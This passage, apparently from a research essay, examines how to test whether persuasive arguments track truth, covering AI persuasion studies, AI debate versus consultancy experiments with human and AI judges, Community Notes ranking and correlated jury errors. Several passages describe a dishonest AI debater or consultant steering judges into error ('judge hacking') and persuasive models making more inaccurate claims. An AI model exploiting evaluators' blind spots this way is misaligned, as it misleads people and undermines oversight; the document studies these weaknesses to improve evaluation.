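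The method helped most when the judge was weakest. With stronger judges, debate did about three points better than the method, perhaps because those judges could follow the arguments and learn from the conflict. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are trying to find the right answer, and they accept that a dishonest model would threaten their method as much as it threatens debate. Such a model could refuse to concede until a partner like GPT-4o gave way.

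## Reflection, further information and lasting belief

An evaluator whose judgment has survived a critic may still change her mind a month later, or when she reads more, or when she finds out how the arguer won her over. People often treat these as one test, but they are three:

- *Persistence*: she still holds the belief weeks later, having heard nothing more about it.
- *Further information*: she would keep the belief if she learned more of the relevant facts.
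- *Endorsement*: she would keep the belief if she learned how she came to hold it.

An old sales trick shows how the tests can give different results. A salesman puts two metal rods into a glass of a householder's tap water and switches on a current, and the water turns brown. He does the same with water from his filter, and it stays clear. The householder concludes that her tap water is unsafe. The brown matter is mostly rust from one of the rods. The filter removes minerals, so the filtered water hardly conducts electricity and the rod doesn't rust.

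She may believe her water is unsafe for the rest of her life, so the belief can easily pass the persistence test. It fails the endorsement test, because she would stop relying on the demonstration if she knew about the rods. Further information, such as a laboratory test, might show that the water is clean. It might instead show lead from old pipes, and then she would keep a true belief while rejecting the trick that gave it to her.

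### What survival adds to the likelihood ratio

A belief's persistence is evidence that it is true only if true beliefs are more likely to last than false ones. The weak method described earlier convinces an evaluator of 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones, a ratio of 1.33. If 40% of her new beliefs last a month, true and false alike, she ends up believing 32% of the true claims and 24% of the false ones, and the ratio is still 1.33. If 60% of the true beliefs last but only 20% of the false ones do, she ends up believing 48% of the true claims and 12% of the false ones, and the ratio rises to 4.

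Any survival test multiplies the ratio of true to false beliefs by s_T/s_F, where s_T and s_F are the shares of true and false beliefs that survive. An experiment therefore has to follow both people persuaded of truths and people persuaded of falsehoods. Most studies of persistence follow only one of these groups, or use political questions with no agreed answer.

### How long persuasion lasts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reported an unusually lasting effect. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory with one group, in three rounds that took about eight minutes, and chatted with a control group about something neutral. Belief fell 16.8 points more in the first group than in the control group, on a 100-point scale.

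The researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change at either point. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. If all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. A second experiment found an immediate effect of 12.3 points but had no follow-up.

*Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead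 of 2,190. The summary still states that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

So the effect is probably durable, but only 27% of the people who argued with the AI in the first experiment ended up below the midpoint of the scale. Most still leaned towards their theory, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. Because the AI always argued against the theory, the study didn't test how long a false belief lasts when an AI has argued someone into it.

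Changes in political opinion seem to fade faster. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about political issues. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

The same study found that the more persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. An instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade. But under that instruction only 62% of the claims made by a newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, and its accuracy rate was 12.5 points lower.

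The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of packing in more claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They did not compare how long the effects of accurate and inaccurate conversations lasted, so the study can't show whether opinions that rest on false claims fade sooner.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed people for longer. They compared AI models with lay people, champion debaters and professional canvassers, all arguing for positions on British policy. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, they contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of 4,055 rated their opinions a second time.

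| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

The human persuaders' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, people whom the AI had persuaded to donate more were no more generous when they received new money four and a half months later. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and almost a third of participants did not return. After the researchers adjusted for these dropouts, the AI's effect on opinions was still larger than the humans'.

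The conspiracy study may have found so little decay because GPT-4 Turbo answered each person's own evidence on a question of fact, and few people hear much more about their theory over the next two months, whereas they hear new arguments about immigration or taxes every week. But the effects of factual information don't always last either. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) found a lasting effect from a large amount of accurate information about American elections, but Song, Chae and Groeling (2026), in *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction*, found in two experiments with nearly 7,000 people that the effect of a successful fact-check was often temporary.

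*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) comes closest to testing persistence on both sides of a question. Chatbots moved some participants' moral ratings up and others' down, and both changes lasted more than two weeks. The evidence is weak because the comparisons involved only about 50 people in one direction and 24 in the other, but it gives no sign that a change in the right direction lasts longer.

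### Why lasting change looked like a sign of good reasons

The idea that lasting beliefs rest on good reasons owes much to the *elaboration likelihood model*, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. Elaboration means thinking about the content of a message. People who care about an issue, and have the time and knowledge to think about it, weigh the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route to persuasion. Others take the peripheral route, relying on cues such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments.

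In an experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman (1981) told students that their university might introduce a demanding final exam. Students who thought it would affect them responded mainly to the quality of the arguments for it, while those who thought it was ten years away responded mainly to whether the proposal came from experts. The model predicts that beliefs people form by the central route will last longer and resist attack better, and later experiments gave this some support.

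A lasting belief need not have come from weighing good arguments. Petty and Cacioppo define a strong argument as one that produces mainly favourable thoughts in people who consider it carefully, and they identify strong arguments by testing them on people. An ingenious argument for a false claim can meet this definition, so a lasting belief shows at most that someone thought about the arguments and liked them.

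The 2026 study of expert persuaders also had results that fit the backward inference poorly. The AI replied within a second, in messages more than five times as long as the debaters', which may have left people less opportunity to think of objections. Under the model, the AI's effect should then fade faster, but the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. Participants could also hardly tell when their partner was misleading them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

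Beliefs can also last, or even grow stronger, for reasons that have nothing to do with the arguments. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) gave students articles attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. One article, on whether atomic submarines were feasible, was credited to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first the trusted sources were more persuasive. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, partly because agreement with the articles from distrusted sources had risen. Psychologists call this rise the *sleeper effect*, and the usual explanation is that people remember the message but stop connecting it with its source.

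In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, a review of later experiments, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) found that the sleeper effect was stronger when people were more able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned that the source was unreliable after hearing it. So a thoughtful evaluator who hears an argument and then learns that the arguer is unreliable may discount the argument that day but believe it a month later.

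Repetition has a similar effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether they were true or false. An arguer can therefore use repetition to support either side.

False information also keeps influencing people after a correction that they understand and remember, which psychologists call *continued influence*. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read reports of a warehouse fire. An early report said that a closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Readers still used the paint and gas to answer questions about the fire, for example to explain the thick smoke. The correction worked better when it came with another explanation, such as arson.

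Researchers disagree about how much corrections help. Chan and Albarracín combined 75 studies of false beliefs about science and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) rejects this conclusion. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) defends the decision to combine two kinds of comparison. One measures how far a correction reduces belief in a falsehood. The other measures how much more corrected people believe the falsehood than people who never heard it. A correction can greatly reduce a false belief and still leave much of it in place.

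A sound judgment therefore need not last. A student who follows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes may forget both the proof and the theorem within a year, but this does not show a flaw in the proof. She may also go on believing the theorem after she has forgotten the proof, which was her reason for believing it.

A belief's persistence is also not enough to show that it is true. People brought up in religions that contradict each other often keep their faith for life, so some of them must be keeping a false belief. Friends and family can help a belief last. Theodore Newcomb found that women who had become more liberal as students at Bennington College in the 1930s mostly remained so 25 years later, and he thought this was partly because they had chosen husbands and friends who agreed with them. If they had joined a conservative circle instead, the same reasons might not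 have kept them liberal.

### Learning more

A true belief can fail the test of further information if you stop adding information too soon. In an example from Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson (1969), you see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother has said that he was miles away at the time, and that his identical twin John was in the library. If you learned that she had said this, you would stop believing that Tom stole the book. If you then learned that she is a compulsive liar and that John doesn't exist, you would believe it again.

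The ideal test is therefore whether she would hold the belief once she knew *all* the relevant facts. Nobody can run that test, so in practice someone has to decide which facts she hears and when to stop.

An arguer can also prepare a listener to ignore facts. Suppose scientists deny a cover-up 90% of the time when there is none and 10% of the time when there is one. A denial should then cut the odds of a cover-up to a ninth of what they were. But if a recruiter convinces her that the scientists are in on it and will deny everything, she expects a denial whether or not there is a cover-up, so hearing one barely changes her belief. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this *evidential preemption*. Her belief will survive a great deal of further information, but its survival is very weak evidence that it is true.

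This suggests looking for *openness to correction*: she would drop the belief if she met good evidence that it was false. That is a better sign than persistence because, like sensitivity, it concerns what happens if the belief is false. But someone can also argue her out of a true belief, as the psychiatrists did with their autistic patients. A person who gives up any belief under pressure is not open to correction in a useful sense.

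To meet the objection, an experimenter needs to count both how often sound corrections remove false beliefs and how often misleading attacks remove true ones, as with the AI models that conceded to each other. If the rates are 70% and 65%, the fact that someone gave up a belief is almost no evidence that the argument against it was sound.

Openness depends on the evaluator, but an arguer can help or hinder it. An honest filter salesman could tell the householder to send a water sample to any laboratory she likes, and to ignore him if it contains less than 10 micrograms of lead per litre. She could then find out if he is wrong, however well anyone argues.

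### Learning how one was persuaded

The philosopher John Christman gives an account of endorsement in his work on personal autonomy. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he argues that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how she acquired it. It is hers only if she did not resist that process when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. He also requires that nothing prevented her from reflecting on the process, and that her reflection be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire, and want to repudiate it, after reflecting on its history in a variety of circumstances.

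Christman writes about desires and values, but the condition also applies to beliefs. The householder would repudiate the way she came to believe that her water was unsafe, while a woman who learned the same thing from a laboratory report would not.

Endorsement has two weaknesses as a test of truth. First, a member of a sect may know exactly how it taught her its doctrines and be grateful for it, because it also taught her what to count as good teaching. Christman's conditions on reflection are meant to exclude such cases, but someone then has to decide which influences distort reflection, and this can be as hard as judging the doctrine itself. Second, a person can get good evidence for a belief after forming it. Once the laboratory has found lead, the householder should keep her belief however much she resents the salesman.

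Other philosophers focus on what the arguer hides. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. On their account, persuasion is open, while manipulation depends on her not noticing it. The rod trick is a clear case of manipulation, since it stops working as soon as she understands it.

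Michael Klenk objects, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), that some manipulation is done openly. A relative who makes someone feel guilty to get his way may know that everyone can see what he is doing, and still succeed. Klenk thinks manipulators are people who don't care whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. His account is closer to what the both-sides test measures, because an arguer who doesn't care about reasons can use the same methods for a true claim and a false one.

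But openness about the method doesn't make an argument strong evidence, as the prosecutor's fully reported investigation showed. An evaluator who learns how someone persuaded her should still ask how often the same method would have persuaded her of something false.

Telling someone only who made an argument may do little to change its effect. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports an experiment with 955 people in which the AI's arguments still worked when they were attributed to a human expert. Learning the source can also lead people to reject an argument for poor reasons. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) examined transcripts of the 2024 conspiracy conversations and found participants who dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible. One told the chatbot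 that it believed anything in writing. That may be a fair general doubt about chatbots, but it doesn't answer any particular piece of evidence.

### How the order of information can decide the outcome

An ideal Bayesian who considers all the evidence reaches the same conclusion whatever order it comes in, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the final odds. Real evaluators stop when they feel sure enough. Suppose an evaluator starts at 50% on a claim and stops once she is at least 90% sure either way. There are five independent facts about the claim, two of which each triple the odds that it is true, while the other three each cut the odds to a third.

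| Order | What she has heard when she stops | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable facts first | Two favourable facts | 90% |
| Unfavourable facts first | Two unfavourable facts | 10% |
| No early stopping | All five facts | 25% |

In each case she has reasoned correctly from true facts, but whoever chose the order determined her conclusion. She could still sincerely say that she had thought about it until she was satisfied.

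The order of information can also affect people who hear all of it. Solomon Asch (1946) read one group a list of traits that ran from "intelligent" to "envious", and read another group the same list in reverse. The first group formed a better impression of the person described. The early words seem to have changed how listeners understood the later ones.

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) found that timing can change whether the first or second of two opposing cases has the advantage. Their participants heard both sides of a damages trial. The first case had the advantage when the second followed immediately and the verdict came a week later, but the second had the advantage when a week separated the cases and the verdict followed immediately. An experimenter's choice of schedule could therefore unintentionally determine which case is more persuasive.

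### Running a test of reflection

A practical test starts with the both-sides test on questions with known answers, and the experimenter also records the evaluator's probability and her reasons. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. *Delay.* After an interval fixed in advance, such as two weeks, she rates the claim again before seeing anything new.
2. *Source disclosure.* The experimenter tells her who or what wrote the case, what instructions it had, how many drafts it produced, and that a random draw chose its side. She rates the claim again.
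3. *Opposing briefs.* She reads the best available case for each answer. The briefs are equally long, and their order is random.
4. *Second judgment.* She gives a final probability without seeing her earlier ones.

Suppose the results are as follows.

| Stage | Believe the claim when it is true | Believe the claim when it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
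| Straight after the argument | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% |
| After two weeks | 48% | 36% | 1.33 | 57% |
| After source disclosure | 44% | 24% | 1.83 | 65% |
| After opposing briefs | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |

Whether a belief lasts doesn't help tell truth-tracking arguments from persuasive ones here, since true and false beliefs faded at the same rate. Disclosure helps a little. The briefs help most, and they also restore a true belief in some people who had lost it.

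The experimenter needs a control group that goes through the same steps without hearing the original argument. If that group also finishes at 60% and 20%, the briefs account for the result and the argument contributed nothing. She should also have some evaluators skip the intermediate ratings, because people who have rated a claim three times may stick to their answer to seem consistent.

Dropouts can distort the result if people whom the arguer misled are less likely to come back. The 2024 conspiracy study assumed that everyone who dropped out had returned to their original belief. This is a cautious assumption for a claim that an effect lasts, but not for a claim that false beliefs fade. For the second claim, the experimenter should also calculate the result assuming that everyone who dropped out still believes what the arguer told them.

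The writers of the two briefs should have the same skill, time and access to evidence, because if the writer for the true answer is much weaker, reflection will lead evaluators away from that answer. Varying the order of the briefs provides a further check, even when nobody knows the right answer. If evaluators usually end up believing whichever answer they read the case for first, their final judgments depend on the order, and the question is still open.

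## Whether an argument works on different evaluators

An argument that works only on people who lack some piece of knowledge, or who share a prejudice, is probably exploiting that ignorance or prejudice, and an evaluator who finds it convincing may share it. A chemist watching the householder's tap water turn brown would have recognised the rust and learned nothing about the water. If an argument also convinces people with other knowledge and other starting beliefs, it is less likely to be exploiting a shared gap or prejudice.

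### The universal audience

Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca made a similar distinction in *The New Rhetoric* (1958), a study of how people argue when they can't prove their claims. They call an argument *persuasive* if the speaker claims only that it holds for a particular audience, and *convincing* if the speaker claims that it deserves the agreement of every reasonable person, an imagined group they call the *universal audience*. A politician who tells farmers that a tariff will raise the price of grain is addressing a particular audience. If he argues that the tariff will make the whole country richer, he needs premises that bakers would accept too.

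Nobody can poll the universal audience. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca say that its agreement is a matter of right, not fact, and that each speaker constructs it from what he knows of other people, so different cultures imagine it differently. They also point out that a speaker can always dismiss someone who disagrees as stupid or abnormal. A speaker who always does this will never find a counterexample. A tester therefore needs real evaluators, chosen before she knows how they respond.

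### Comparing how far people move

Two people can both respond correctly to an argument and still disagree afterwards, because they started in different places. The tester should therefore compare the direction and size of the change in each person's belief. The natural measure of size is the number by which the argument multiplies the odds. Suppose three evaluators start at 10%, 50% and 90% on a claim and hear one of two arguments:

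| Belief before | After argument A | A multiplies the odds by | After argument B | B multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 4 | 80% | 36 |
| 50% | 80% | 4 | 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 97% | 4 | 80% | 0.44 |

Argument A has the same force for every evaluator, although their beliefs remain far apart. Argument B brings them into complete agreement, but only by moving one strongly toward the claim and another away from it. The evaluators are probably not weighing B's content, and may instead be adopting whatever confidence the arguer expresses.

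An argument can legitimately move some evaluators more than others. A statistical argument may multiply a statistician's odds by 50 and leave a novice's unchanged because the novice can't follow it. A statistical argument that moves novices but not statisticians is a reason for suspicion. Experts can make the same mistake, as many mathematicians did with the Monty Hall problem, but their resistance should still count for more than a novice's, provided their expertise bears on the claim and the tester didn't identify them as experts by their verdict on it.

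Two people can even have good reasons to change their beliefs in opposite directions. If a drug company announces that its trial found no side effects, someone who thinks the company is honest will worry less about the drug, while someone who thinks it makes such announcements only when it has something to hide will worry more. The tester can check whether this explains the difference by asking both people what they think of the company.

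Evaluators also differ in how they judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment on debates in which one side's case exploited a cognitive bias, and compares judges by the reasons they gave. Those who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with the biased debater in 2 of 8 cases, and the others in 119 of 188, though eight judgments are too few to establish much. Judges whose comments alluded to a bias did no better than those who mentioned neither a bias nor a flaw, siding with the biased debater in 8 of 13 cases.

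### Judges who start with opposite beliefs

Two experiments showed AI debates to judges chosen for their beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports the earlier one, which had 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o acted as the debaters and the consultant, and the judges could question it over three rounds.

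The researchers also tracked each judge's confidence, counting a rise as positive when her answer was right and negative when it was wrong.

| Judges | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, consultancy | Confidence shift towards the truth, debate | Confidence shift towards the truth, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% | +15.3 | −12.6 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | +14.6 | +6.9 |

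Debate moved both groups towards the truth by nearly the same amount, which is the pattern to hope for. Consultancy moved them in opposite directions, mainly because they reacted differently when a consultant attacked a right answer. Mainstream judges gave up the right answer in 46 of 76 such sessions, and sceptics in 25 of 64. When a consultant correctly attacked a wrong answer, the two groups gave it up about equally often, mainstream judges 78% of the time and sceptics 72%. Being talked round by a consultant therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 for mainstream judges and 1.8 for sceptics. Sceptics may have been warier of a confident adviser, but the experiment can't show this. Each judge also took part in several sessions, so the gap is less certain than it would be if the sessions were independent.

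The two groups differed less than their labels imply. Before hearing any arguments, the sceptics judged the specific claims almost as accurately as the others. Some true claims, like the one about cloth masks, fit a sceptic's outlook. So the experiment shows that debate helps people with different outlooks, but it provides less evidence about whether debate helps people who start out badly wrong on the question itself.

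Carro and colleagues dealt with this by building the disagreement into their questions. They picked ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of specific statements that depended on the general belief. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably think that American policy in the 1970s only funded exploratory research, when in fact the government restricted an existing market. Across five experiments with 507 people, about half of the judges began with the false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements in three short turns each.

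The rise in accuracy after debate mentioned earlier, from 41.3% to 57.6%, had no counterpart in consultancy. Accuracy there was 51.3% before and 48.8% after, but judges' confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The published percentages allow us to work out how many judges changed their minds in each direction:

| Format and judge's general belief | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
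|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 6 of 18 (33%) | 2 of 29 (7%) |
| Debate, false belief | 13 of 36 (36%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Consultancy, true belief | 10 of 19 (53%) | 11 of 29 (38%) |
| Consultancy, false belief | 6 of 20 (30%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |

Debate corrected about a third of the mistaken judges, whichever general belief they held, and misled few of those who were right. Consultancy corrected 41% of the mistaken judges but misled 44% of those who were right.

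These are small numbers, and neither group's improvement after debate was statistically significant on its own. The debate judges also started ten points behind the consultancy judges, which left them more room to improve. After the debate, judges with the false belief were still correct only 44% of the time. A tester who looked only at each group's final accuracy would conclude that debate had failed with them, although it changed as large a share of mistaken answers in their group as in the other.

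### AI judges with assigned beliefs

The results were different for AI judges. The models mostly had the facts right, so Carro and colleagues couldn't find judges with false beliefs and instead assigned each one a true or false general belief in its instructions. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after they read a debate.

| AI judge | Assigned the true belief | Assigned the false belief |
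|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 read the same debates and moved towards whichever belief they had been assigned, though Claude's shifts were small enough to be chance. The debates' content therefore cannot have determined the direction of the shifts. Under consultancy, Claude resembled the evaluators who heard argument B. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it had been assigned the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it had been assigned the false one, as one would expect if it deferred to the consultant regardless of its assigned belief.

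The instructions may explain part of this. They asked each judge to respond from its assigned perspective but also to revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and a model might follow the first instruction and neglect the second. Without assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and had no clear effect on the other large models. Smaller models' accuracy depended heavily on presentation. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second.

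In the COVID-19 study, AI judges given humanlike personas were more accurate than people after debates (78.5% compared with 70.1%). Carro and colleagues' AI judges with assigned beliefs ended up close to the human level. Carro and colleagues suggest that the difference may depend on how strongly an assigned belief overrides what a model knows. An AI judge with an assigned belief may therefore not respond to arguments as a person who holds that belief would.

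### Rewarding agreement across camps

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, applies a version of this test to millions of ratings. Contributors write notes to add context to posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, because a simple average would let the larger or more active political camp decide which notes appear. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn generalised the idea as *bridging-based ranking*.

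The system fits a model to all the ratings. As *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) sets it out, the predicted rating by user u of note n is

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this user is. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the model infers from the pattern of ratings without anyone labelling users as left or right. Their product is positive when the user's viewpoint matches the note's slant and negative when they clash. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness beyond what viewpoint and leniency explain. Fitting the model minimises its squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values of each term. The penalty is heavier on the helpfulness terms than on the viewpoint terms, so the model attributes high ratings to shared viewpoint where possible.

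According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), X shows a note if iₙ is at least 0.4. Suppose a rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, μ is 0.2, all users are equally lenient, and the two camps sit at +1 and −1 on the scale. Ignoring the penalties, two notes might come out like this:

| Note | Ratings from camp +1 | Ratings from camp −1 | Simple average | fₙ | iₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
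| Partisan | 90 people, average 0.9 | 10 people, average 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| Bridging | 50 people, average 0.7 | 50 people, average 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

The partisan note has the higher average because more of its supporters rated it. The model puts its helpfulness at the midpoint between the camps, 0.5, and subtracts μ to get 0.3. Ratings from another thousand supporters would not raise that midpoint.

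The model measures whether people of different viewpoints like a note, not whether it changes their beliefs or is true. A note can pass while repeating a mistake common to both camps, and an accurate note will fail if one camp strongly dislikes it. In terms of the conditions from the theory of knowledge, such a system should be fairly safe but low in adherence, and the evidence points that way. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccination Misinformation*, checked 205 notes and judged 97.5% of them accurate. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the American election for which contributors had proposed accurate notes. X was not showing a note to all users on 209 of these posts (74%).

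The 97.5% accuracy figure doesn't show how much the bridging rule contributes. If 80% of proposed notes are accurate, the odds that a shown note is accurate are about 10 times the odds for a proposed note. If 95% are accurate, the odds are only about twice as high. Measuring the rule's contribution would require counting the inaccurate notes that the system turned down.

The rule also depends on which disagreements the model can represent. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X uses a one-dimensional viewpoint scale to avoid overfitting, and expects to add more dimensions as the data grow. If people divide differently over vaccines than over taxes, a single scale can classify two people as opponents even when they agree about the subject of the note.

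Raters also have a reason to guess the eventual verdict on a note instead of judging it themselves. If the note's iₙ falls below −0.05, X classes it as not helpful, which can count against its author and the raters who marked it as helpful. If raters guess to protect their records, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had judged the note themselves.

### Majorities and shared mistakes

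The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 why independence matters to a jury. If five judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2%.

Real judges often make the same mistakes, because they have the same training or because some questions mislead nearly everyone. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models this by letting the share of judges who would answer correctly vary from question to question around an average p. The share follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. The correlation ρ is 0 if every question is equally hard, and close to 1 if the judges nearly always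 give the same verdict. With p at 60%, the model gives:

| Correlation between judges' errors | Five judges, majority right | Unlimited judges, majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 60% |

Even a modest correlation among judges removes most of the benefit of a large jury, and the study measured high correlations among AI judges. In juries of copies of one model, they were between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 and around 0.7 for MiniMax on one benchmark. Predictions of a jury's accuracy that assumed independent judges were typically off by 8 or 9 points, while the corrected formula was off by less than one.

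Testing an argument on different models is a limited check, because the models can make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three other models agreed with one AI judge in 82 of the 83 cases where that judge was confident but wrong according to the answer key. Some of these may be mistakes in the key, since four judges who agree against it are sometimes right. AI judges can also share a tendency to accept wrong answers. For the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as correct, so all three may well accept a plausible wrong answer.

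Better ways of combining scores can protect against a few faulty judges, but not against a mistake that most judges share. *RoPoLL* shows that a single faulty judge can distort a panel's average score without limit, and proposes a robust average that tolerates faults in up to half of the panel.

Carro and colleagues also grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and counted their votes. The majority answer was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Most of the gain came from the debate. Individual judges in a largely overlapping sample were right about 61% of the time after debates, so the unweighted vote added little. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would have been right about 67% of the time.

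Weighting by confidence helped because people who were sure after a debate were more often right. Those at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where people talked with a single AI adviser, perhaps because the debate judges had heard the opposing case. But AI judges with an assigned false belief were less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

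Discussion did not help people. After talking in small groups, their accuracy was 62.2%, compared with 63.0% before, while their confidence rose by five points. Among AI judges it depended on the panel. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was outvoted tended to give way, and judges who were right gave way more often than judges who were wrong:

| Panel | Outvoted judges who gave up the right answer | Outvoted judges who gave up the wrong answer |
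|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The gap in the uniform panels could be chance, or could reflect how firmly the models held to their assigned false belief. The difference between uniform and mixed panels of seven is much clearer. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the uniform panels' accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. But the mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, so the experiment can't show which helped.

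### Juries against an arguer who looks for weaknesses

All these figures are averages over questions the researchers chose, but a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards questions the judge gets wrong. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) call this *judge hacking* in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. Carro and colleagues argue that a jury could reduce the risk if its members have different biases. If they share the same biases, adding more members would not remove the error.

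To see where diversity among evaluators helps, suppose doctors and engineers are each right 80% of the time on most questions, but only 30% of the time on questions that mislead their own profession.

| Jury of five | Right on questions that mislead doctors | Right on questions that mislead engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Five doctors | 16% | 94% |
| Three doctors and two engineers | 49% | 72% |

If the two kinds of question are equally common, the mixed jury is right 60% of the time and the doctors 55%. The gap is wider against an arguer who can choose the question, because he will pick the kind that the jury judges worst. The mixed jury is then right 49% of the time and the doctors 16%. With a third profession that had its own blind spot, a jury of two, two and one would be right at least 72% of the time. An experiment that measures only average accuracy will therefore understate the value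 of a diverse jury. Carro and colleagues' experiment has this limitation, as they acknowledge, because their debaters argued fixed statements.

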